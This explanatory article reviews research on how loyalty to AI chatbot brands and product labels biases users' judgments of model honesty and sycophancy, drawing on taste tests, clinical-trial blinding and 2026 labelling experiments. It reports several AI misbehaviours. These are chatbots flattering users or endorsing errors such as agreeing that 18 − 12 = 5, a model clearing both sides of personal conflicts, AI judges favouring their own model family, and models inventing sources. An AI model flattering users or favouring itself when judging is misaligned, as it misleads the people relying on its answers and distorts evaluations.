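# How loyalty to AI products biases users' judgments of model honesty and sycophancy

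## Brand loyalty, informal safety assessments and blinding

People who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often judge whether the underlying language models are honest, flattering or safe. Many of these judgments are informal safety assessments, made without a fixed protocol from a personal trial, a forum post or a screenshot. The person usually knows which company's model wrote the answer and may already like or dislike that company, so brand loyalty could bias the judgment. The usual remedy is blinding, which means not telling people which product they are evaluating. Researchers have studied loyalty, expectation and blinding for decades, mostly with products other than AI, but few have directly measured how loyalty to an AI product changes judgments of honesty.

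In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she is about to leave her job and open a bakery with four months of savings. The chatbot calls her decision brave and well thought through, praises her passion, and says in its last line that more savings would be safer. She posts a screenshot. A devoted user of that chatbot calls the answer kind because it encouraged her and still mentioned the money. A critic of the company calls it sycophantic because the one thing she needed to hear came last and was put too gently. The reply supports both readings, and nobody who reads the thread can tell whether the two would have swapped verdicts if the screenshot had shown a rival's logo.

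### Attachment, loyalty, expectation and reputation

Brand attachment is a person's bond with a product or its maker. *Beyond Attitudes* (Park, MacInnis and Priester, 2006) describes it as a "cognitive and emotional bond connecting the brand with the self", and distinguishes it from a favourable opinion. A person who rates a chatbot highly can still stop using it without regret, whereas an attached user would feel the loss.

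Brand loyalty is a lasting tendency to choose and defend one product, whether from attachment, habit or good experience. In *Whence Consumer Loyalty?*, Oliver (1999) proposed that it develops in stages. At first, loyalty rests on information about the product's performance and lasts only as long as that performance does. Repeated satisfaction then leads people to like the brand, and counter-arguments weaken this kind of loyalty less easily. Next they intend to keep buying it, and finally they do so out of habit. Oliver noted that little research had tested this sequence. Watson, Beck and colleagues (2015) analysed 163 studies in *Building, measuring, and profiting from customer loyalty* and warn against inferring loyalty from behaviour alone, because people also buy repeatedly when they have no good alternative. For example, an employee whose firm licenses a single chatbot may use it every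 day without feeling any attachment to it.

Expectation is how good a person believes an answer will be before reading it. Reputation is what people in general believe about a product or its maker. Both can exist without loyalty. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may expect a good answer from it after reading one review.

In practice, loyalty to an AI product is hard to measure separately from judgments of its honesty. Passikoff's *AI Loyalty* reports a survey of 2,008 regular AI users by Brand Keys, a consultancy that sells loyalty measurements. The largest component of the firm's loyalty score, at 30%, includes the perceived honesty of the AI. Because the score is built to rise with honesty ratings, a correlation between the two could not show that loyalty had changed anyone's judgment.

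The halo effect occurs when a general liking for something raises a person's rating of its separate qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, demonstrated it with 118 students and a Belgian college instructor who recorded two interviews, one warm and one cold. Most students who saw the warm interview found his physical appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Another 34 students who watched the tapes without sound rated his appearance almost the same in both, so his looks had not changed between recordings. Most of the students who were asked denied that liking him had influenced their ratings. Those who had seen the cold interview tended to believe the reverse, that his looks and accent had made them like him less. Because people can be unaware of this influence, a chatbot user's sincere assurance that the brand did not affect their judgment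 is weak evidence.

Nisbett and Wilson also cautioned that correlated ratings do not prove a halo effect. People may like a chatbot and call it honest because it is both likeable and honest.

### When a preference is a bias

A devoted user may have relied on one chatbot for a year to check contracts and seen it catch mistakes that a rival missed. Her preference is not a bias, because she learned it from evidence. Some definitions of loyalty obscure this distinction. Sheth and Park define brand loyalty as a "positively biased" tendency in feeling, evaluation or behaviour. If "biased" means mistaken, every loyal user judges wrongly by definition, and no experiment could find one who judges fairly.

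A more useful definition of bias is the part of a rating that changes when only the name changes. A researcher might show the bakery answer to a group of devoted users under their favourite's name, and to a similar group under a rival's name. If the groups give average honesty ratings of 8 and 6 out of 10, the two-point difference is the label effect, which is the change in a rating that a name or description causes while the content stays the same. Keller's 1993 concept of brand equity is a close precedent from marketing. *Brand Equity, Attachment, and the Self* explains it as the difference that knowledge of a brand makes to how consumers respond to its marketing.

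In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent peer reviewers the same paper and changed only the author's name. Among reviewers who saw a prominent researcher's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw a little-known author's name. Relative to the anonymous version, the prominent name lowered the rejection rate by 25 points and the little-known name raised it by 17. More of the invited reviewers agreed to take part when they saw the prominent name, so the groups may have differed somewhat. Reputation alone, without loyalty, could produce the gap.

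If AI users judged a model differently when they knew its brand, the difference could come from loyalty or from the product's reputation. To attribute it to loyalty, a researcher would have to find a larger difference among loyal users than among people who know the product's reputation but have no tie to it.

One can also reasonably object to treating every label effect as an error. If one company's models have invented sources more often than another's, a careful reader should be more doubtful of an unfamiliar citation under that company's name. This is a fair use of evidence when the reader cannot check the claim, but it does not justify a label effect on questions the text itself settles, such as whether the bakery answer left its warning to the last line. Label effects on honesty ratings are therefore easiest to interpret when the researcher already knows which answers are true.

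### Why honesty and sycophancy are hard to check

A model is honest when it says what it has grounds to believe true and admits what it does not know. For example, if asked for the birth date of an obscure painter it has no information about, an honest model says it does not know instead of confidently giving a date. An honest model can still be wrong if its training text contained an error.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 because the user said so. Friendliness alone is not sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots that separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters who found a chatbot more obsequious tended to think less of its information,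 while those who found it more excited tended to think better of it.

Users can time a chatbot's replies and run its code to see whether it works. Honesty is harder to check because people usually don't know the answers to the questions they ask. They would also need to know what the model had grounds to believe, which they can't tell from the reply.

Sycophancy is also hard for users to judge, because they would need to know how the model responds to people who hold the opposite view. Naveed and Fain (2026) made that comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, giving GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side. With no special instructions about its manner, the model cleared both narrators of blame in 392 pairs, about a quarter. A narrator who saw only one of those conversations could not have known that the model had also cleared the other side.

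Users who are busy with a task may miss sycophancy even when they can compare two chatbots directly. Bo and colleagues had 24 students, all novices in machine learning, repair two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the endorsing chatbot. Yet their ratings of the two for helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, and 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy. People can recognise sycophancy in other conditions. When *The Social Sycophancy Scale* asked raters about it directly, they rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones. Perhaps users who are focused on a task miss heavy flattery that they would notice if asked about it.

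Flattery is also pleasant, which can affect trust. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model's competence and integrity more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with different versions of one model. On average, participants rated their trust in the unmodified model at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement. The instructions may also have made the model's tone cooler, so disagreement is not the only possible cause of the lower trust.

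However, users do not always place the most trust in a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave a balanced chatbot a higher average trust rating (5.49) than one that reinforced their opinions (5.17) or one that opposed them (4.56).

These experiments varied the chatbot's behaviour, not its brand, so they did not test the effect of loyalty. Attachment could plausibly worsen users' judgments. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, argues that emotionally dependent users may struggle to tell when a reply calls for scepticism. That is an inference from related research, and the effect on honesty ratings has not yet been measured.

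### Four points at which loyalty can enter

In an informal assessment, loyalty can affect which prompts users choose, how they interpret ambiguous answers, whether they excuse failures and which results they post.

**Choice of prompts.** A devoted user is likely to test a model on the work she already does with it, which may be mostly work it does well. A critic may test it on a question it recently got wrong. Both can report accurately what they saw and still reach opposite conclusions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) examines vibe-testing, in which people compare models by trying their own prompts and judging the answers by feel. The study found that tailoring both the prompts and the criteria to a user can change which model wins. It used simulated user profiles, so it shows that these choices can matter, but not whether loyal users make them unfairly.

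Nisbett and Wilson point out that the word "impetuous" suggests different behaviour when it describes a warm person than when it describes an angry one. Words like "supportive" may work the same way for chatbots. In the study by Bo and colleagues, some participants took an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that the content might be wrong, while others said it encouraged them to ask questions. The researchers did not connect these reactions to brand loyalty, but they show that users can interpret the same tone differently, so a prior liking for a chatbot could influence how they judge its answers.

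**Excusing failures.** Park and colleagues count forgiving a brand's mishaps among the behaviours that distinguish loyalty from mere preference. Chatbot users can always blame a failure on the prompt they wrote. Several of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* blamed their own prompting for behaviour that had been designed into the sycophantic chatbot. They had no reason to be loyal to an experimental program, so people evidently make this excuse even without loyalty. The excuse is sometimes correct, since leading questions do invite agreement. A user shows bias when she blames her prompt for flattery from her favourite chatbot but blames the company for flattery from a rival.

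**Posting of results.** Watson and colleagues expected loyal attitudes to increase word of mouth more than habitual buying does, because strong opinions are easy to pass on. Suppose a model flatters its user in 4 of 20 trials. A loyal user posts three of the answers without flattery, and a critic posts all four flattering ones. The screenshots are all genuine, but a reader who counts them would estimate the rate of flattery at about 57%, when it is actually 20%.

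### What single and double blinding can reach

In single blinding, the person who rates the answers does not know which model wrote them, but the person who runs the test does. In double blinding, neither knows until the ratings are final. (In academic journals, "double-anonymised" review means that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, which Huber and colleagues call a minimum requirement for unbiased review.) Someone who tests two chatbots alone, in two browser windows with the logos showing, is not blinded at all.

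The rater can be a member of the public, as in a pairwise arena, where users vote between two answers to the same prompt and the service turns the votes into a ranking. The rater can also be an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Naveed and Fain used an AI judge to grade emails that participants had written with a chatbot's advice. They withheld from the judge which version of the chatbot the participant had used and whether the email was a first or final draft.

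| Point of entry | Single blinding | Double blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Does not reach it if the organiser selects the prompts | Stops the organiser from adding or dropping prompts to help a known model, but not from starting with a favourable set |
| Reading of ambiguous answers | Reaches it, unless the rater recognises the model | Reaches it, on the same condition |
| Excusing of failures | Reaches the rater's excuses, but the organiser can still discard a favourite's bad run | Reaches both people's excuses until they learn the names |
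| Posting of results | Does not reach it | Reaches it only if they commit to publication before they learn the names |

Blinding fails if the judge can tell from the answer which model wrote it. Such identity leaks are a serious risk because models' answers differ in length, layout and recurring phrases, and a devoted user may know her chatbot's style well. AI judges have a related weakness called self-preference, which means they tend to favour answers from themselves or their own model family. Removing the model's name may not prevent this if the style remains.

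Prompt selection needs a separate safeguard, such as a list of prompts that someone with no stake in the outcome finalizes before the test begins. Blinding also doesn't make flattery less appealing. The woman with the bakery plan would probably enjoy the same praise from an unnamed model.

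## What hiding the brand changed in taste tests and clinical trials

In 1964, Ralph Allison and Kenneth Uhl had drinkers rate the same lagers with and without labels. According to the personal-finance magazine Money, a few hundred volunteers received five popular brands that experts considered noticeably different in taste. Drinkers rated their preferred brands higher when they could see the labels, but showed almost no preference for any beer over another when they couldn't.

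The beer was the same in both conditions, so the label caused the change in ratings. This resembles loyalty because seeing the name raised drinkers' ratings of the brand they already favoured. However, they may have chosen that brand for its reputation, and the experiment does not separate the effect of loyalty from that of reputation.

### What drinkers could tell apart

People often cite the 1964 result as proof that beer drinkers cannot distinguish brands by taste and smell. When Uhl returned to the question with Mauser in *Allison & Uhl Revisited*, they counted only three published marketing studies that had tested the claim directly, and called the support for it "somewhat mixed". Ratings are also an indirect test, because a drinker may notice that one lager is more bitter than another and still like them equally.

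A triangle test directly measures whether people can tell products apart. Each taster receives three samples, two of them identical, and tries to pick the odd one out. WARC, a marketing information service, reports that 138 volunteers tried this with Budvar, Heineken and Stella Artois, and their success rate was close to the 33% expected from guessing. These are similar mass-market lagers, and the same volunteers might easily have told a lager from a stout.

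*Probably not the best lager in the world* comes closer to testing loyalty. Its participants valued three beers, first blind and then with the bottles in view, under rules that gave them an incentive to state their true valuations. They could not identify their preferred lager blind. Once they saw the brands, their average valuations changed, and the change was larger for the brands they preferred most. Loyalty could produce that pattern, but valuations of the other brands changed too, so reputation probably explains part of the effect. Preferring a lager is also a much weaker tie than attachment.

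The best-known cola experiment, which Samuel McClure and colleagues published in 2004, combined taste tests with brain imaging. People who did not know which drink was which split evenly between Coke and Pepsi, according to Stanford Law School's *Neuro-Cola* (2008), a report of a talk by McClure. When people did know, the brand name of one of the drinks strongly influenced which they said they preferred, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in *Your favorite taste or your favorite brand* (2005). The Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew* likewise says that people rate Coke higher from a cup that carries its name than from a plain one.

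The even split shows that neither drink was the overall favourite, but individual drinkers may still have had real preferences. The group would also split evenly if half the participants reliably preferred the taste of Coke and the other half Pepsi.

In the imaging part, a scanner measured changes in blood flow in participants' brains as they received the drinks. In the blind condition, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people judge how much they value something, correlated with which drink a person preferred. Knowing the brand changed both the brain responses and the stated preferences. One interpretation is that cultural messages about a drink can outweigh its taste. The scans are compatible with this interpretation but do not establish it, because a different brain response to a named drink could mean that the drink tasted better, or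 that the name brought back memories while the taste stayed the same. The scans also cannot show whether the cause was loyalty or familiarity with a famous name.

*Strange Brew* describes an experiment that helps to show whether information changes how something tastes or only how people score it. Researchers served beer with balsamic vinegar in it and told some people about the vinegar before they tasted it, some afterwards, and some not at all. Only the people who knew beforehand gave significantly different ratings. If people had only adjusted their scores to seem consistent with the information, those who learned afterwards should have done so too, so knowing about the vinegar first probably changed how the beer tasted. The experiment tested knowledge of an ingredient rather than a brand, but the result suggests that raters who learn a product's name only after tasting it may be nearly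 as well protected from bias as those who never learn it.

Drinkers may not know whether the label swayed them, so asking them would not settle the question. *The Sense and Nonsense of Consumer Product Testing* (Raghubir, Tyebjee and Lin, 2008) revisited taste tests as a way to identify "blindly loyal" consumers, starting from evidence that cues such as a product's appearance affect how it tastes without people's awareness. The students who denied that liking an instructor had affected their ratings of him were similarly unaware of the influence.

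### Bad news about a favourite brand

People also judge products on reports of failures they did not witness. In three studies, Ahluwalia, Burnkrant and Unnava (2000, *Consumer Response to Negative Publicity*) found that the effect of negative information depended on consumers' commitment, meaning a strong tie to a brand that they intend to keep. Committed consumers argued against the information and so kept more of their good opinion, while less committed consumers gave it more weight.

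A devoted user of a chatbot who reads that it invented a court case might reply that one error proves little, or that the lawyer should have checked. Both points are reasonable, but the research suggests that she would think of them more quickly than someone with no tie to the product.

*Moderators of the negativity effect* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2009) studied attitudes towards a retailer and found that commitment softened the effect of moderately negative publicity but gave no protection when the publicity was extremely negative. *Product Recalls and the Moderating Role of Brand Commitment* (2014) combined a laboratory experiment with a study of real recalls and found that committed customers reacted less badly than others to minor recalls but worse to serious ones. Loyalty can therefore bias a judgment in either direction. A user who excuses her chatbot's flattery for months might condemn it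 more harshly than a stranger would after a failure she considers a betrayal.

In *When negative news fails to deter*, Xue, Zhang and Zhang (2026) separate how much risk people see from how much it matters to them. They surveyed 189 Toyota owners and potential buyers in China, recruiting some through the company's official owner communities. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate statements such as "I love Toyota very much" and statements about the danger of an accident and the disapproval of friends.

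More attached respondents saw slightly less risk. The correlation was −0.148, so attachment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in perceived risk. Attachment was more clearly linked to how perceived risk related to the intention to buy. The coefficients that Xue and colleagues report imply that, among weakly attached respondents, intention was about 0.31 points lower for each extra point of perceived risk. It was only 0.05 points lower at average attachment and 0.21 points higher among strongly attached respondents, although the evidence that the relationship actually reverses is weak.

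If chatbot users are similar, an attached user might notice nearly as much sycophancy as anyone else but mind it less. A survey that asked only whether she planned to keep using the chatbot would then be a poor measure of how honest she thinks it is.

Surveys like this one show association, not cause, and Xue and colleagues call their own findings correlational. Attachment may lead people to discount risk, or years of driving a Toyota without trouble may make people both fond of the brand and unworried by general warnings. Despite the study's title, respondents read no news story as part of it, so the survey did not measure how attached people react to new bad news. Xue and colleagues also conclude that attachment changes how much trust reduces perceived risk, but the statistical interaction they cite comes from a model that predicts intention to buy, so it cannot support that conclusion.

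### Unblinded assessors in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, an assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may hope that it works, and that hope can influence borderline decisions about whether a patient has improved. Judging a chatbot is more like assessing a patient than tasting beer, because the assessor is supposed to report a fact about someone else rather than a personal preference.

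Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Both groups of assessors judged largely the same patients, so differences between patients could not easily explain a gap between the two groups' results.

The researchers compared the odds ratios from blinded and unblinded assessors. Suppose 100 patients receive a new wound dressing and 100 receive the old one. A blinded assessor counts 40 unhealed wounds with the new dressing and 50 with the old. The odds of failure are 40 to 60 with the new dressing and 50 to 50 with the old, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.67. An unblinded assessor judges ten borderline wounds in the new-dressing group to be healed, and so counts 30 failures instead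 of 40. The odds ratio falls by 36%, to 0.43, which makes the new dressing look better.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues found the same average exaggeration, 36%, in the real trials (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). Unblinded assessors were generally optimistic, recording 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors among control patients and 35% fewer among patients who received the experimental treatment.

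Very few of the assessors' decisions produced this bias. In the trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Many of their disagreements presumably cancelled out, because reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. In a trial of plasma exchange for multiple sclerosis, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have removed it.

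A 2013 follow-up by the same team examined outcomes that assessors score on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, reports the follow-up's finding that unblinded assessors made treatments look better by 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect.

### Why a larger study found no average difference

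The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), reached a different result. It compared trials that had blinded assessors with other trials of similar treatments that did not. For subjective outcomes, it drew on 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials). The ratio of the odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 1.18. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.64 would match the earlier finding. Hróbjartsson was a senior member of this team too, and the researchers wrote that the result surprised them.

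Both findings can be correct because they come from different comparisons. The 2012 study compared two judgments of the same patients, while MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can differ in much more than blinding. For example, unblinded trials may more often take place in ordinary clinics, where patients follow the treatment less strictly and benefit less from it. That smaller benefit could cancel out any inflation of the results by unblinded assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues raise this possibility, but they would normally expect weaknesses in unblinded trials to exaggerate the effect of blinding rather than hide it. Adjusting for several such weaknesses, one at a time, made little difference.

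The assessors may also have differed, since some hope strongly that a new treatment will work and others have no such hope. Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may be ones whose organisers already suspected bias. Even among the 21 trials in the 2012 study, the results varied so widely that Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 36% as a standard correction. The within-trial comparisons are good evidence that knowing the treatment can bias an assessor, but MetaBLIND is a good reason to doubt that the bias is close to 36% in an average trial.

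Later work has not settled the disagreement. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled comparisons across trials and within them, and concluded that unblinded assessors "may" exaggerate benefits based on the first kind and "probably" do based on the second. For side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for unblinded assessors, meaning no average difference from blinded ones. The figure was almost the same for subjective outcomes alone.

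Subjective outcomes are likely to show more bias because they leave more to interpretation. An assessor has almost no room for interpretation when recording whether a patient has died, but a great deal when judging whether a patient's mood has "improved". For this reason, *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* considers ratings by assessors the most open to bias. All 18 of the trials it reviewed that relied on such ratings reported blinding their assessors.

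The statistical support for this idea is weak. In the 2012 study, unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 45% for clearly subjective outcomes and by 7% for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. MetaBLIND found no clear trend. The 2012 study also scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of how much they wanted the treatment to succeed. This score is the closest these studies come to measuring loyalty, and it was not significantly related to the size of the bias.

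### From drinks and patients to chatbots

A few borderline decisions can also change a comparison between chatbots. Suppose a tester reads 100 answers from each of two chatbots, and a blinded rater would call 20 of each set sycophantic. The tester knows the names and excuses five of her favourite's sycophantic answers as merely friendly. She reports 15 sycophantic answers against 20, so her favourite appears to flatter people a quarter less often than its rival. She and the blinded rater agreed on 195 of the 200 answers, so she could correctly believe that she judged nearly every answer fairly even though her comparison was wrong.

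A chatbot's user is like a patient as well as an assessor, because she receives the advice and then reports how good it was. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to blinded or unblinded conditions. In trials of complementary and alternative medicine, unblinded patients' reports exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. Moustgaard and colleagues' own comparison across trials was too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect of blinding patients. The patients in the review were responding to what they believed about their treatment, and nobody measured whether they felt loyal to it. Experiments that change only a chatbot's description can test the effect of such expectations more directly.

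The size of the effects in taste tests probably does not apply to chatbots. Labels strongly influenced how drinkers rated lagers they could barely tell apart. Two chatbots may give answers that differ plainly in content, so the name would have less influence on users' judgments. The label could matter a great deal when both answers are competent and similar, but hardly at all when one is obviously wrong.

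Someone who enjoys cola more from a branded cup is not making a mistake, because she really does enjoy it more. The same is true of someone who finds a chatbot's manner more pleasant because she likes the company. But if a chatbot cites an article that does not exist, the citation is false regardless of which company made the chatbot.

Many tests of honesty can measure outcomes that leave little room for judgment. For example, a tester could ask each chatbot about a set of invented painters and count how many birth dates it supplies. A devoted user and a critic who read the same answers should reach the same count, much as two assessors in a clinical trial should agree on whether a patient has died.

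Sycophancy often has no such answer key. A tester can check whether a chatbot changed a correct sum because the user objected, but has to judge whether the reply to the woman with the bakery plan put its warning too gently. That judgment is closer to scoring a patient's mood than to recording a death. Hiding the chatbot's name is more useful for that kind of rating, if the style of the answer does not reveal which model wrote it.

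## Experiments that change only what users are told about a chatbot

Researchers can measure the effect of a chatbot's reputation by giving everyone the same chatbot and varying what each person is told about it. If they assign the descriptions at random, a reliable difference between the groups' average ratings must come from the description. Huber and colleagues tested peer reviewers in the same way, keeping a paper the same and changing its author's name.

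Two experiments from 2026 applied the method to chatbots that people actually used. One misdescribed a model's capability, and the other its country of origin.

### How the two experiments worked

In the capability experiment, published in July 2026, 162 people in the United States each used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. The researchers used public benchmark results to rank the models in each family as top, middle or bottom. Before starting, each participant saw a web page that described their model as one of these three ranks. A third of the participants read an accurate description, a third read one that rated their model too high, and a third read one that rated it too low.

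Each participant then did three tasks with the chatbot, spending at least five minutes on each. They prompted it to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job at a furniture dealer, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" from C, R, T and W. The best entry in each task won $10, so participants had a reason to try hard whatever they thought of the model.

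Participants rated the model before the first task and again after the last. They rated how useful and easy to use it was on one questionnaire and how intelligent it seemed on another. The second used a seven-point scale between opposite adjectives, such as "ignorant" and "knowledgeable".

The experiment on nationality tested whether people resist arguments from a rival country's chatbot. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, recruited 403 US adults through a service that matches its samples to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read about a new model called either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both names were invented, and all participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

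Participants first rated their agreement with one of two statements: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid. After reading the description, they rated their trust in the model. GPT-4o then argued for the opposite view over three rounds of conversation. Afterwards, participants rated the model's objectivity and again gave their opinion on the statement.

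### First impressions

In the capability experiment, the description changed people's opinions of the chatbot before they typed anything. Participants whose chatbot was oversold rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those whose chatbot was undersold. This gap is 0.66 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The description had a smaller effect, 0.43 standard deviations, on how useful and easy to use people expected the chatbot to be.

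These figures probably understate the effect of the description. A third of the oversold group and a third of the undersold group read about a middle-ranked model, so the two groups' descriptions partly overlapped. Comparing only people who read about the top model with people who read about the bottom one would probably show a larger gap.

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling. Participants whose model was undersold rated it 0.53 standard deviations lower than participants given an accurate description did, whereas those whose model was oversold rated it only 0.12 higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. Perhaps people already assume that a chatbot is intelligent, so praise adds little. If loyalty works similarly, loyal users might show bias mainly by rating rivals harshly, but the experiment did not test this.

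The Chinese label lowered what Liu and colleagues call human-like trust, which covers a model's benevolence and integrity. One question asked whether the model was "sincerely concerned" about users' problems. Participants who read about ZhengheAI gave ratings 0.26 standard deviations lower than those who read about DiscoveryAI. The effect is small, but it concerns sincerity, which is closer to honesty than anything the capability experiment measured.

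The label did not lower functionality trust, meaning belief that the model is competent. An equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a chosen size, ruled out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more. Participants apparently thought a Chinese company could build a chatbot as good as an American one, but were less sure that it would act in their interests.

These participants had not yet seen anything the model wrote, so it was reasonable for them to judge its sincerity by reputation alone. Their doubt would become an error if it persisted after they had seen the model's answers, which are better evidence.

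### Ratings after use

In the capability experiment, the gap in perceived intelligence narrowed once participants had used the models. The oversold group still gave higher ratings than the undersold group, even though its models were worse on average. Two-thirds of the oversold participants used a bottom-ranked model and two-thirds of the undersold participants used a top-ranked one, because a description cannot oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst.

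The same feature of the design makes the narrowing hard to interpret, because participants may have given less weight to the description as they gained experience, or they may have noticed that some models were better.

In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) compared suggestions of equal quality. In two experiments with 1,260 participants in total, they used introductory statements to raise or lower expectations. Higher expectations led to more favourable ratings, and judgments were more distorted when quality was further from what people had expected. People tended to adjust their ratings unconsciously. Because the researchers controlled expectations, the results are good evidence that expectations cause some of the difference in ratings, but they do not show that a company's name would have an effect of the same size.

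In the capability experiment, some participants' opinions of their model rose during the session while others' fell. The quality of a participant's work did not predict the change, with coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither reliably different from zero. Participants' own reports of whether the model had met their expectations were a much better predictor (0.47 and 0.50). A participant who scored one standard deviation higher on met expectations tended to raise her ratings by about half a standard deviation more. Growing confidence in one's own ability to do the tasks also predicted the change well (0.47 and 0.36).

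The researchers concluded that, even after using a model, people "are still rating the pitch, not the product". The evidence for this is weaker than the coefficients suggest. After each task, participants said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. Someone whose opinion of a model has just risen will naturally say that it exceeded their expectations, so the two answers may be almost the same judgment.

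The researchers reply that the questions used different scales, came at different times and referred to different things, and that the questions about confidence concerned the user rather than the model. But a participant who enjoyed the session could have answered all of them generously. The researchers did not randomize whose expectations were met, so the correlation does not establish that met expectations caused the change of opinion.

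Participants may also have had little idea how good their work was. The person who submitted "Cat Rabbit Turtle Watermelon" might have been content with it, not knowing what other people had come up with. If so, output quality failed to predict opinions because participants could not tell how their work compared, whether or not the description affected their judgment.

The researchers extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, arguing that the votes partly measure how well companies manage expectations. This does not follow directly from the experiment, because participants saw a model's name before they rated it. Arena voters see names only after voting, so their expectations about a particular model could affect their votes only if they recognised the model from its answer.

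After the debates about surveillance and social media, participants gave the supposedly American and Chinese models similar ratings for objectivity. The difference was not statistically significant, but the equivalence test narrowly failed to rule out a small effect of 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.063). Liu and colleagues did not ask about human-like trust again. Participants' doubts about the supposedly Chinese model's sincerity may have faded during the conversation, or participants may have kept them while judging its arguments fair.

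### The quality of the work and the power to persuade

Better models helped people produce better work, whatever description they had read. The researchers had GPT-5 score every entry in the capability experiment against a list of criteria, and human raters did not see most of the entries. The model's real rank predicted the scores (coefficient 0.44, p = 0.0006), but the description's effect was not statistically significant (coefficient 0.14, p = 0.276). Real rank affected the job applications and the funny phrases but not the pictures, because the same image generator drew every picture.

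The descriptions did affect how people worked. On the task with the letters, oversold participants tended to send short commands and ask again quickly if they disliked the result. Undersold participants sent longer messages and more often built on the chatbot's previous reply, for example by naming an idea they liked and asking for more on that theme. Apparently neither approach produced much better work than the other.

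However, the experiment was too small to show that the description made no difference to the work. The reported coefficient and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.39, and the top of that range is almost as large as the estimated effect of a better model.

The scores were also imprecise. Three people rated 54 entries from each task, and their ratings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.30. GPT-5's ratings matched the human ratings about as well as the human ratings matched one another. For entries produced with GPT models, the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the human ratings was 0.18, too low to distinguish from chance. The real model clearly affected the work, but imprecise scores make small effects harder to detect, so the experiment may have missed a smaller effect of the description.

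The evidence on persuasion is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average agreement with the position GPT-4o defended rose from 25.4 before the conversation to 35.8 after it. Participants who thought the model was Chinese changed their minds about as much as those who thought it was American, and the equivalence test ruled out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more.

The transcripts showed the same pattern, with participants moving towards the model's position at a similar rate under both labels. This comparison used ratings from GPT-5.5, which was not given the labels, of the opinion in each of the participants' 1,209 messages. Only ten messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin: 6 of the 666 written to the supposedly Chinese model and 4 of the 543 written to the supposedly American one.

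With three messages each, those totals imply that 222 people in the final sample saw the Chinese label and 181 saw the American one. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who could not correctly recall the model's name or country. If most of those excluded came from one group, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label, for example in how carefully people read.

Persuasion is also different from trust. The debates concerned matters of opinion, and a participant can weigh an argument that social media harms concentration without deciding whether the speaker is sincere. But when she is given a statistic she can't check, she has to decide whether to believe the source, so a label might have more influence on whether people accept unfamiliar facts.

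Other labels may reduce persuasion. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which models became less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. They suggest that Americans may react more strongly to political opponents at home than to a rival country. Another possible reason is that an accusation of bias bears more directly than nationality on whether to believe a model.

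### Labels and flawed arguments

Readers can judge whether an argument is logical from the text alone, without trusting its author. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label could still affect that judgment. They had 505 people in the United States rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, and half the comments contained a fallacy. In one of these, the commenter argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal over the years, so people should stick to the tradition.

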